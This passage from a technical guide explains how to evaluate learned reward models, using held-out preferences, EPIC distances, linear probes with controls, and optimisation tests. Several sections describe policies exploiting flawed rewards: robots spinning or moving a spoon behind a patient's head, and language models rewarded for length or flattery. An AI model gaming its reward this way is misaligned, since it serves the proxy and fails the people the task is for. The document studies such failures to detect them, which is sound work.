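The margin of error is wider for pairs taken from a ranking, because they are not independent. A random ordering of four test plays has a 1 in 24 chance of getting all six pairs right, compared with 1 in 64 for random guesses on six unrelated pairs. With dozens of test plays or prompts, the builder can estimate this margin fairly by resampling whole plays or prompts and recomputing the accuracy each time. With only twelve ranked plays, the builder can spare almost none for a test group.

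### What the patterns indicate

Mistakes in the labels limit the score of even a perfect reward. If each label matches the person's true preference with probability 0.9, the true reward scores 90%. Two people who make independent mistakes at that rate agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs, so the limit is somewhat higher than the rate at which raters agree.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
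| Training accuracy far above test accuracy | The fit includes accidents of the training plays | Raise λ, use fewer features or collect more plays |
| Test accuracy still rising with more labels | Too few labels | Collect more |
| Test accuracy flat, well below the ceiling | The features lack something, or λ is too large | Lower λ, then try another encoder |
| Test accuracy flat, near the ceiling | Label noise | Use a different test, since this one has little left to measure |
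| Perfect fit to shuffled training labels | The last layer can fit noise | Ignore training accuracy |
| Test accuracy above chance on shuffled labels | Leakage | Correct the split or retrain the encoder |

A gap between training and test accuracy isn't enough to reject a reward, since training accuracy means little when features outnumber training pairs. A reward that scores 100% on training pairs and 85% on test pairs predicts better than one that scores 75% on both.

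The learning curve should show the number of plays or prompts as well as the number of pairs, and each point should be an average over several random subsets. Otherwise, a gain from one play that happened to be in the subset can look like a trend.

If the test plays have the same fault as the training plays, none of these patterns will reveal it. In the shooting game, a reward for survival time would rank every test play correctly if hits and survival time rose together in those plays, as they did in the training plays.

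### High accuracy and bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. They recorded a well-trained policy while replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, so the recordings varied widely in quality. In each pair of recordings, they labelled the one with the higher true return as preferred, without errors.

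The largest training set contained every pair from 324 plays, or 52,326 preferences. Testing used 1,770 pairs from 60 other plays, so the split was by trajectory. For each task, the researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
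|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards were at fault, since they ranked the bad policies above the good ones. In Reacher, the learned return was 45.0 for the failing policy and 3.4 for the one trained on the true reward. The same comparison can also show that a failure came from policy training instead. In a fourth task, the simulated runner HalfCheetah, the policy succeeded only 33% of the time even with the largest training set, but the reward ranked the policies correctly, with a learned return of 191 for that policy and 816 for the good one.

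The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast. In the training plays, angular velocity was weakly positively correlated with the true reward, so the learned reward increased slightly with speed. This effect didn't change the ranking of ordinary plays, but it became large at the speeds the trained policy reached. In Feeding, the learned reward used the signed distance between spoon and mouth, while the true reward used its absolute value. Nearly all recorded plays approached the mouth from the front, so the two rewards agreed in the data. The trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

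More labels helped in only one of the three tasks. As the number of preferences grew from 780 to 52,326, success in Feeding rose from 6% to 60%, while success in Itch Scratching never got above about 1%. In Reacher, success rose from 4% to 10%, but the average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

Tien and colleagues trained a small network end to end on low-dimensional states, such as the 11 numbers that describe the arm and target in Reacher, rather than using a frozen encoder. Their study shows what held-out accuracy can miss, but it does not test freezing the encoder. The inputs contained everything the true reward depended on, so these failures are closest to the wrongly weighted feature in the shooting game. A reward learned on a frozen encoder can also weight features wrongly, and the encoder may have lost a feature the reward needs. The researchers chose tasks that exhibit the problem,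 so we cannot estimate from their results how common it is.

### What made the rewards worse

Many of the inputs were distractors, inputs that the true reward did not depend on. In Reacher these were the joint angles, the angular velocities and the target's coordinates. Removing them improved the policy drastically but improved test accuracy only slightly. The policy's performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors left in. In Feeding, removing distractors did not help, because the misleading input was the signed distance, which the true reward does use. A language model's 2,048 features probably include many distractors for any one person's preferences, and freezing the encoder doesn't remove them.

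Label noise did damage that didn't show in the accuracy score. The researchers simulated raters who chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, discounted earlier events in a play, skipped pairs in which both plays were bad, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The Bradley-Terry raters mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Rewards trained on their labels had test accuracy at least as high as rewards trained on perfect labels, but produced much worse policies. The same was true of the raters who skipped pairs. In these experiments, rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than rewards that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy.

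The outcome can also depend on the random seed. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds with deliberate false cues. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. The water calms when the agent stops at the goal, so calm water coincides with success, but it also calms if the agent stops anywhere else. They trained each method with five random seeds, and good and bad results differed mainly in how often the reward had picked up the false goal. In one task, standard preference learning had an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. A penalised last layer on fixed features has only one solution, so this variation would have to come from the encoder's training.

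### The distance between two rewards

Tien and colleagues also compared the learned rewards directly with the true one, using a distance called EPIC. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues designed it to ignore differences that don't affect which policy is best (*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, 2020). These include differences in scale and potential shaping, which adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to s′, where h is any function of the situation and γ is the discount on future rewards. These additions cancel along a trajectory, except for a term that depends on where the trajectory starts.

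EPIC first removes the shaping. For a step from s to s′ with action a, it replaces R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the average is over an action A and situations S and S′, all drawn independently. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps, the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so it is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

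Tien and colleagues measured the distance to the true reward twice, once on the states in the training plays and once on the states seen during policy training. The noise comparison comes from the Feeding task. The table also gives the correlation corresponding to each distance.

| Learned reward | Distance on training states | Distance on policy's states |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 0.165 (ρ = 0.95) | 0.130 (ρ = 0.97) |
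| Noisy labels | 0.136 (ρ = 0.96) | 0.164 (ρ = 0.95) |
| Smaller network | 0.233 (ρ = 0.89) | 0.598 (ρ = 0.28) |
| Larger network | 0.210 (ρ = 0.91) | 0.707 (ρ = 0.00) |

The reward learned from noisy labels correlated better with the true reward on the training states but worse on the states the policy reached. A test on recorded plays would therefore favour the wrong reward. These differences in correlation are only about 0.02 and are averaged over three runs. The comparison of network sizes shows the same reversal with a much larger effect. The larger network's reward was slightly better on the training states but had no correlation with the true reward on the states the policy reached.

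A missing input was easier to detect. When the researchers hid the food information from the reward in Feeding, the distance on the training states was 0.684, compared with 0.165 when the reward had all the inputs.

EPIC needs the true reward, or a trusted stand-in, so it is mainly a research tool. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that, to remove shaping, EPIC has to evaluate the learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are unreliable. EPIC also ignores any constant bonus added at every step. Such a bonus makes no difference in a task that never ends, but in a game that ends when the player dies, it rewards survival, as probably happened in Beam Rider. To detect the bonus with EPIC, the builder would have to treat "game over" as a state with zero reward and include it in the coverage distribution.

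### Why a small error on the data does not limit the loss

A reward with low error on held-out test data can still have high error on the situations the trained policy produces. Let ε be the reward's average squared error on the test data, and suppose the policy produces each situation at most K times as often as it occurs in the test data. The average squared error on the policy's situations is then at most Kε. If the policy always produces a behaviour that makes up one in 10,000 of the test situations, K is 10,000 and the bound is 10,000ε. If the behaviour never occurs in the test data, no finite K exists and the test gives no bound.

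Gleave and colleagues prove a bound with the same dependence. The regret, the true return lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one, is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward. With γ = 0.99, K = 1 and D = 0.13, the bound is 208‖R‖, roughly as much as any policy could lose. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that EPIC does not bound worst-case regret under its own definition of regret. The paper proposes distances that bound it from above and below, but computing them requires knowing how actions change the environment.

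Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a reward model with frozen features and a fitted last layer. They prove that the error in predicted reward differences, averaged over the compared pairs, shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons. They also construct a case where the policy resulting from the learned reward stays bad however large n is.

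There are four actions, and the true weights are −1 and 0.1. (The proof adds a third feature that is always zero and a limit on the length of the weight vector.) All but one of the n comparisons are between actions 1 and 2. The remaining one is between actions 2 and 3, and the rater picks action 2, the worse one, with probability 27%. The last column gives the learned reward when this happens and n is large.

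| Action | Features | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The policy then chooses action 1 and loses 1.0 compared with action 4. Averaged over both possible answers to the single comparison, the expected loss never falls below 0.1. A held-out test drawn from the same mix would consist almost entirely of comparisons between actions 1 and 2, which the learned reward predicts as well as the true reward does. This example is a worst case built for the proof, so it rules out a general guarantee but does not show how often real data are this lopsided.

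The data contain enough information to choose well. Action 4 differs from action 3 only in the second feature, which n − 1 comparisons have tested, while the apparent advantage of action 1 over action 3 depends on a single label. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each policy's predicted return, which is similar to using the 5% lower bound. The loss of the policy chosen this way shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, provided the comparisons cover the features of the best policy. The proof assumes that the true reward is linear in the features, so the guarantee does not apply if the encoder has lost a feature that the reward depends on.

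### Benchmark scores and results after training

Developers of language models often choose reward models by their accuracy on public sets of comparisons. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" in *Lecture 8* of a course on training with human feedback. How well it predicts the final result seems to depend on how the developer uses the reward.

The less demanding use is best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed language model writes N answers and the reward picks one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores were a good guide to how well a reward model does this. *PRMB* (2026) tested reward models on counselling dialogues and ranked them by how closely the answers they chose resembled those of real counsellors. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.70 with scores on PRMB's own benchmark and 0.63 with scores on RewardBench 2, a difference too small to show that either benchmark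 is the better predictor.

Accuracy is a much weaker guide when the language model is trained to maximize the reward. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, treating a separate reward model's scores as the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Most of their tests measured accuracy on the prompts used in training, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain the weak correlation.

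Individual comparisons also show that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to training results. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same language model with each of two reward models that had similar benchmark scores. One version kept improving, while the other's quality fell sharply even as its reward rose. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily give better results after training. Answers kept getting longer with its 7-billion-parameter reward model, but their length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

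The difference between the two uses fits the inequality above. Best-of-N only chooses among answers the original model writes, so K is at most N. Training can move the model to answers that were extremely rare under the original model. This explanation is an inference across studies that used different models and measures of quality.

Another reason, which Shang and colleagues identify, is that some ranking errors do no harm. Their training method makes an answer more likely when its reward is above the model's current average. If the reward ranks a bad answer above a good one but both are below that average, training still makes the bad answer less likely. Some errors even help. In one simulation, the true reward was 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre but more common one, and −1 for all others. Training on these rewards stalled at the mediocre answer, while training with that answer's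 reward falsely set to −1 led directly to the best one.

They therefore propose a harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a ranking error if the rejected answer scores below the average reward of the model's answers to that prompt. A builder can compute it by sampling some answers to each prompt from the model before training. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain in true reward also stayed below 0.4.

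## Testing whether the features contain what people care about

Held-out preferences show how often a reward is wrong, but not why. If a reward doesn't respond to factual accuracy, for example, the encoder may have lost that information, or the features may contain it while the last layer gives it no weight. The builder therefore has to check separately whether the features record the attribute and whether the reward responds to it. New labels can correct the last layer's weights, but only if the frozen encoder has kept the information.

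### Reading an attribute from the features

A linear probe is a small model, usually logistic regression, that predicts an attribute from frozen features. It needs its own labels, which describe the attribute instead of a preference, such as whether an answer contains a factual error. The procedure is:

1. Collect a few hundred fresh examples, and label each one for the attribute.
2. Run the frozen encoder on them once and store the features.
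3. Fit the probe on one group of plays or prompts, with a penalty on large weights, and test it on another group.
4. Repeat with control labels, described below.

A linear probe suits this purpose because the reward's last layer is also linear. If u·φ predicts the attribute, adding c·u to the reward weights w adds c times that prediction to the reward. A successful probe therefore shows that some last layer could use the attribute. If a linear probe fails and a small neural network succeeds, the features contain the information, but a linear reward can't use it.

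A failed probe is weaker evidence because, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, it shows only that a linear probe could not read the property at the chosen point in the network. Other layers may contain the property, or the probe may have had too few examples.

The examples also have to separate the attribute from whatever usually accompanies it. Suppose a builder probes the shooting game's blended encoder for hits, using the three recorded plays. Their features are 4, 10 and 18 and their hits are 2, 5 and 9, so halving the feature gives the exact number of hits. For the idle play, the same probe predicts five hits, but there were none. Testing the probe only on ordinary recordings would not have revealed that the encoder had lost the information needed to count hits.

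### Controls for the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the features of ELMo, a language model. As a control, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its tag.

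| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call this difference "selectivity". The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have reached most of its score by memorising words. Weight decay and a much smaller hidden layer made the network more selective. Dropout, the most common way of regularising probes, did not reliably do so.

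For a reward model, prompts or plays take the place of words. If ten answers to the same prompt are split between the training and test groups, a probe can score well by memorising which prompts had mostly accurate answers. The matching control gives each prompt one random label. Keeping all of a prompt's answers in one group prevents this memorising, so the control should then score no better than chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled the labels of whole sequences in this way, ten times per setting. On a task with two possible answers, the control probes scored within 0.2 points of 50%, while the real probes were almost perfect.

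A probe can also rely on a cue that correlates with the attribute, such as length, and fully random labels don't test for this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success from a language model's internal state at different positions. Success rates vary by position, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. To test for this, the paper includes a control that shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control. A builder who suspects that a probe relies on length can group answers of similar length and shuffle the labels within each group.

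Selectivity is less useful for comparing encoders. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the features came from a model with random weights. This accuracy therefore depends on the features as well as the probe, so an encoder can look less selective because it represents individual words more clearly.

### Probing reward models on six qualities

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied linear probes to existing reward models. Its benchmark, MRMBench, covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, the researchers froze the reward model, trained a linear classifier on its final features using between about 9,800 and 14,700 labelled answers, and tested the classifier on roughly 1,000 more. The benchmark has an easy version with two classes per quality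 and a hard version with three.

They found that no reward model ranked high on all six qualities. They also trained ten reward models, used each to train a copy of the same language model, and compared the probe scores with the results. The correlation was above 0.8 for every quality. For overall quality it was 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the benchmark RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench. However, the ten reward models differed only in base model (3B or 8B) and number of training preferences (50,000 to 400,000). More data could improve both the probe scores and the trained policy, so the correlation may be weaker among reward models that differ in other ways.

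The accuracies are hard to interpret without a control, because the classes are uneven. In the complexity data, 12,016 training answers count as basic and only 1,859 as expert, so a classifier that always predicts "basic" is right 87% of the time. The table compares two published reward models, GPM-Llama and RM-Gemma, with one of the baselines, Gemma 2 2B, on the easy version.

| Quality | Commonest class in training data | GPM-Llama 8B | RM-Gemma 2B | Gemma 2 2B baseline |
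|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 53% | 90.9% | 54.5% | 68.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 60.1% |
| Correctness | 60% | 72.6% | 74.5% | 58.8% |
| Coherence | 68% | 69.9% | 72.5% | 64.9% |
| Complexity | 87% | 91.1% | 90.9% | 88.4% |
| Verbosity | 75% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 74.2% |
| Average | 67% | 79.6% | 74.4% | 69.2% |

RM-Gemma's scores look like those of a probe that always picks the most common class in the test data. Five different reward models score exactly 90.9% on complexity. UltraRM, a 13B model, has the same six scores as RM-Gemma to within 0.1 points, but in a different order, as if someone had shifted the columns. RM-Gemma also scores 71.7% on helpfulness in both the easy and the hard version, which use the same definition of "helpful".

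If this reading is right, a probe that learned nothing from the features still beat the Gemma baseline by five points on average. GPM-Llama, which has the highest average in the table, would be clearly better than constant guessing only on harmlessness. Its features may still contain the other qualities, since each probe trained for only one pass over its data. A builder can avoid the ambiguity by computing accuracy for each class and averaging them, so that constant guessing scores 50% on a two-class task.

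Huo and colleagues also compared layers of two reward models and found that the last layer gave the best probe accuracy. If a probe can't detect an attribute there, earlier layers are still worth trying, since adding them improved the rewards in the ProbeRM experiments.

### Checking whether the reward uses the attribute

A linear reward splits into one contribution per feature. For two plays A and B,

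R(B) − R(A) = Σ w_j (Φ_j(B) − Φ_j(A))

so the builder can list the terms and see which ones decide the comparison. In the shooting game, the penalised fit gave hits and tens of seconds a weight of 0.41 each. Compared with A, the idle play loses 0.82 for its two missing hits and gains 3.28 for its 80 extra seconds. The reward therefore prefers it by 2.46, entirely because of survival time.

This works well when the features have names, as with the 20 qualities that a language model can propose. It works badly for the unnamed features of a neural network, because the same reward can be broken down in many ways. Suppose an encoder outputs the sum and the difference of hits and time. A reward for hits alone is then half the sum plus half the difference. The idle play's return of 0 breaks down into contributions of 5 and −5, although hits and time each contribute 0.

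Huo and colleagues propose another way to see what a reward relies on. They cluster the features of labelled answers for each of the six qualities and measure how far a new answer lies from each cluster's centre. They take a small distance to mean that the reward relies on that quality. But the distance depends only on φ, not on w, which determines whether the reward uses a quality. The distances would be the same for a reward with zero weight on everything related to harmlessness.

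The distances may be more useful for recognising unfamiliar answers. Huo and colleagues trained a policy without the answers that were far from every centre, and its win rate was 62.5%. The win rate was 57.3% when they kept every answer and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random.

To test what the reward uses, a builder can change one attribute of an input, run the edited input through the encoder and measure the change in reward. The builder also has to edit attributes that should not matter. With the blended encoder and a weight of 1, removing all nine hits from play C lowers its return from 18 to 9, which suggests that the reward uses hits correctly. But adding 90 seconds of hiding to C raises its return from 18 to 27, so ten seconds of survival adds as much reward as a hit.

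### Damaging one quality at a time

Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on ProbeRM, their reward built from five linear probes on frozen features. They had a language model, DeepSeek-4.1-flash, make five damaged versions of each of 200 good answers, one for each quality. Human reviewers checked and corrected the edits so that each mainly harmed the intended quality. The 4B version of ProbeRM then scored the original and damaged answers from 1 to 5.

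Each row of the table gives the average fall in all five scores after one kind of damage. The last column gives the share of answers whose matching score fell.

| Damaged quality | Accuracy score | Compliance score | Clarity score | Coverage score | Fidelity score | Matching score fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.153 | 0.107 | 0.058 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 88.0% |
| Compliance | 0.332 | 0.633 | 0.274 | 0.386 | 0.389 | 95.5% |
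| Clarity | 0.630 | 0.858 | 0.929 | 0.673 | 0.578 | 100% |
| Coverage | 0.059 | 0.085 | 0.066 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 87.5% |
| Fidelity | 0.125 | 0.159 | 0.076 | 0.105 | 0.174 | 100% |

In every row, the matching score fell the most. The probes can therefore distinguish the five kinds of damage to some extent, so the features must contain some information about each.

Comparing the types of damage within each score gives less encouraging results. Damaging clarity lowered the compliance score by 0.858, nearly as much as it lowered the clarity score and more than damaging compliance did. It also lowered the accuracy score by 0.630, about four times as much as factual errors did, so a user can't conclude from a low accuracy score that the answer is inaccurate. Only the clarity score dropped most sharply under its own kind of damage, although Wang and colleagues describe every probe as doing so.

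Another measure of spillover is the matching score's share of the total fall in each row. That share is 25% to 33%, compared with the roughly 20% expected if the probes could not distinguish the qualities at all.

Some spillover is legitimate, because a garbled answer may really fail to follow instructions. The clarity edits may also have been harsher than the accuracy edits, but nobody measured their severity on a common scale. Another result suggests that the probes measure more than general quality. Wang and colleagues removed the part of each score that the other four scores predict, and did the same for the teacher models' labels. What remained of the matching scores and labels had correlations between 0.59 and 0.79.

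ProbeRM's reward is the average of the five scores, so the table also shows how the reward responds to each edit. It fell by 0.73 when clarity was damaged but by only 0.10 when accuracy was damaged. If the edits were about equally severe, a policy trained on this reward would gain far more from clearer writing than from correcting its facts. A builder could check the severity by having people rate how much worse each edit makes the answer. Scoring a paraphrase that damages nothing would also show how much the scores change from rewording alone.

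### Searching for a feature nobody has named

Probes and edits require the builder to name the attribute first. When nobody knows what is missing, the encoder's distances can suggest where to look. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|R(A) − R(B)| = |w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B))| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖Φ(A) − Φ(B)‖

The returns of two plays differ by at most the length of w times the distance between their features. If w has length 1 and the features are 0.1 apart, the returns differ by at most 0.1, and the reward can't predict that people will choose one play more than 52.5% of the time. If people actually choose the same play 95% of the time, the returns should differ by about 2.9, so w would need a length of at least 29. If the features are identical, no w can give the two plays different returns.

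So if people judge two plays very differently but the encoder places them close together, it has lost or nearly lost something they care about. A builder can search for such pairs:

1. Run the encoder on a large pool of unlabelled plays or answers, and rescale the features to a similar spread.
2. Find the closest pairs. For a language model, compare only answers to the same prompt.
3. Drop pairs whose raw inputs are also nearly identical, unless a small difference could matter, as in computer code.
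4. Have several people judge each remaining pair and say how strong their preference is. Allow them to answer that they have none.
5. Examine the pairs with strong, agreed preferences, and work out what they have in common.

In the shooting game, this search finds the pair made up of B and the idle play. The blended encoder gives them identical features, but the person strongly prefers B. Choosing questions by the reward's uncertainty would miss this pair.

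Most close pairs won't expose a lost feature, because a good encoder places similar things together. If one close pair in 50 does, 100 independent pairs have an 87% chance of including at least one. The pool also has to include recordings where hits and survival time don't rise together. Otherwise the blended encoder never places a good play next to a bad one, and no close pair can show that it lost the difference between hits and survival time.

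This test follows from the algebra, but how often it finds lost features in practice is unknown. A short distance doesn't prove that the encoder has lost a distinction, because the encoder may represent it in a direction that varies little. A linear probe trained on the suspected attribute can then recover it. If even a flexible probe fails with plenty of examples, the encoder has probably lost the attribute.

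### Low confidence as a warning sign

Another approach looks at how well any reward on the current features explains a person's choices. Bobu and colleagues developed it for robots that learn from demonstrations and physical corrections. They use the Bradley-Terry constant β, which is 0 for someone who chooses at random and high for someone who nearly always picks the option with the higher reward. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it along with the weights:

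1. Start with a probability for every combination of weights and β.
2. When the person gives a demonstration or correction, compute how likely it was under each combination.
3. Multiply each combination's probability by that likelihood, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

If some weighting explains the input well, a high β becomes more probable. If none does, only a low β can account for the input, which Bobu and colleagues treat as a sign that the robot lacks a feature. A low β also makes the likelihood nearly the same for all weightings, so the robot learns little from input it can't explain.

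The method also works for preferences. Suppose the three labels in the shooting game are joined by a fourth that ranks the idle play below A. With separate features and all the weight on hits, the four labels have a joint probability of 0.82 at β = 1. With the blended feature, that probability is only 0.002. Lowering β to its best value, 0.17, raises it to 0.14, compared with 0.06 for random choices. The low β shows that the blend explains these labels badly.

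β depends on the units of the features, so the builder has to choose the threshold for low confidence on data where the features are known to be adequate. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, uses such a threshold to decide how a robot should react to a correction. Above it, the robot updates its weights as usual. Below it, the robot stops and asks the person to teach a new feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* uses the same trigger.

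The estimated confidence, β, is a poor way to detect missing features when the encoder already provides many. With 2,048 features and 500 preferences, some weighting usually fits every label, so β is as high as the prior allows even if the features leave out something people care about. Bobu and colleagues tested their approach on robot movements with only a few features. They say that more expressive sets of rewards will explain almost any single input, and that only a lot more human input can reveal that something is missing.

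For a large encoder, a builder can fit w on the training preferences and then estimate only β on held-out ones. A low β could also mean that w overfits, which the builder can check by seeing whether β rises as the training set grows.

### Telling a missing feature from careless answers

Random mistakes by the rater also lower β, so a low value doesn't prove that a feature is missing.

Asking the same question again helps to separate the two explanations. A careless rater's answers will vary, while a rater who cares about something the features omit will give the same unexplained answer each time. The best fit with the blended encoder gives the person only a 27% chance of ranking A above the idle play, so noise of this kind would produce that ranking five times out of five about once in 770 tries.

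A builder can turn this into an estimate of the noise. If a rater's mistakes are independent each time, they agree with themselves as often as two such raters agree with each other. When the rater repeats a share a of their answers, the share that matches their true preference is

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If people repeat 82% of their answers, q is 0.9. Random mistakes then can't explain why a learned reward's accuracy levels off at 70% even with many more labels. The repeated questions should come on another day with the options swapped, because people remember their answers and may favour one side of the screen.

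Consistent raters don't prove that the encoder is at fault. A rater may consistently prefer longer answers out of habit, and raters with different tastes can each be consistent while no single reward fits them all. The builder should therefore estimate consistency separately for each rater and look at the pairs the reward gets wrong. Errors caused by careless rating should be most common where the options are nearly equal, while a missing feature tends to produce errors in pairs of one kind, such as those where a player hides.

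### Features that demonstrations leave unclear

Sometimes the features are all present, but the person's demonstrations give little information about one of them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) detects this from how much each feature varies across demonstrations. Someone guiding a robot arm that carries coffee might keep the cup upright every time but pass a laptop at very different distances. The demonstrations alone don't show whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

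Merker and colleagues first establish how much variation is normal by simulating people who attend to each possible subset of features and ignore the rest. They record how much each feature varies when the simulated people attend to it and when they don't. The robot compares the real demonstrations with these two distributions and picks the subset of neglected features that best explains their variation. A language model screens out features that seem irrelevant to the task.

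The robot then says, for example, that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take this distance into account. When it refits the reward, it gives the new demonstrations a high β for the features it asked about and the original demonstrations a high β for the other features.

In simulation, each learner started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features, then received up to five more. Asking about the detected features generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about random ones, and came close to a version that was given the neglected features. With four irrelevant objects added to the table, the method still did at least as well as asking about random features.

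In a study with a real robot, 12 people gave extra demonstrations under three conditions. On a normalised scale of true reward, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. It worsened by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its current behaviour. Much of this difference came from a special weighting of the demonstrations. Without it, naming the feature also made the learned reward worse, by 0.017, and when all three conditions used it, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study tested whether the explanation helped but not whether the robot could detect the neglected feature.

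The follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, uses the same diagnosis to choose comparisons. Merker and colleagues keep what the robot inferred from the demonstrations about well-covered features, discard what it inferred about neglected ones, and set the weights of irrelevant ones near zero. Averaged over 20 simulated settings, this beat standard question selection by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. But if the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discards a useful weight and needs new answers to recover it. In the user study, the researchers again gave the robot the correct diagnosis.

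With preferences instead of demonstrations, a high posterior variance for a feature's weight gives the same warning.

All of these methods need the feature to be among the candidates, because the robot can't measure how much a feature varies if it doesn't compute it. The features also need names that people understand, since nobody could answer a question about feature 37 of an encoder. If the list omits the distance to the laptop, another feature that varies with it, such as the distance to a person sitting beside the laptop, may look neglected instead. The robot would then ask about the person, and unless it also asks whether anything else matters, the user may never mention the laptop.

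## Testing the reward by optimising it, and repairing it

Probes and edited inputs mostly help a builder who already suspects a particular feature. Training a policy on the reward can also reveal problems that nobody suspected. The policy moves towards whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that nobody thought to record, and people can then watch what it does.

Optimisation is the most severe test of a learned reward because it selects for errors. The learned reward is the true reward plus some error, so an answer can score highly because either is large. Suppose the learned reward is right except on one kind of bad answer, which makes up one in 10,000 answers and gets the highest reward of all. A held-out test with 1,000 pairs has an 82% chance of containing no such answer. Picking the answer with the highest learned reward out of 10,000 selects one 63% of the time, and a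 policy trained on this reward for long enough will produce almost only such answers.

Developers of language models usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. With a penalty of strength c, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(R / c)

so an answer whose reward is too high by e becomes exp(e/c) times as likely, relative to other answers, as it would be under the true reward. With c = 0.1 and an error of 1, that factor is about 22,000. A stronger penalty shrinks the factor but also holds back real improvements.

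### How to run the test

1. Record some deliberately bad behaviour, such as doing nothing, looking busy without achieving anything, or seeking out damage. For a language model, write padded answers, flattering answers and confident wrong ones.
2. Compute the learned return of these recordings and of some ordinary ones, with the 5% lower bound if there is a posterior. Repeat this with all recordings cut to the same length.
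3. Train a policy on the reward and save a copy at regular intervals. With a language model, start with best-of-N sampling for growing N, which needs no training.
4. Ask people to compare each saved policy's behaviour with the starting policy's, without telling them which is which. In an experiment, a game score or a larger reward model can replace the people.
5. Plot the learned return and the judged quality against the number of updates.
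6. Take recordings from the point where the two curves separate, add them to the preferences, refit and return to step 2.

If the learned return rises while quality falls, the reward is at fault. If the learned return never rises, policy training has failed, and the result provides little evidence about the reward. The first two steps take little compute with a frozen encoder, because it only has to run once on each recording.

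### Idle policies in five games

Brown and colleagues scored bad policies in this way with their Atari rewards, which use a frozen encoder. They trained four policies partway on the real game score, labelled A (weakest) to D (strongest), and added an idle policy that never acts. The table compares the idle policy with the range from A to D.

| Game | Steps survived, idle | Mean return, idle | Mean return, A to D | 5% lower bound, idle | 5% lower bound, A to D |
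|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 99,994 | 102.5 | 17.1 to 57.6 | −1,557.1 | 7.9 to 31.5 |
| Breakout | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.5 to 13.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 6.2 |
| Enduro | 3,322 | 245.9 | 324.7 to 526.2 | −31.7 | 48.2 to 192.9 |
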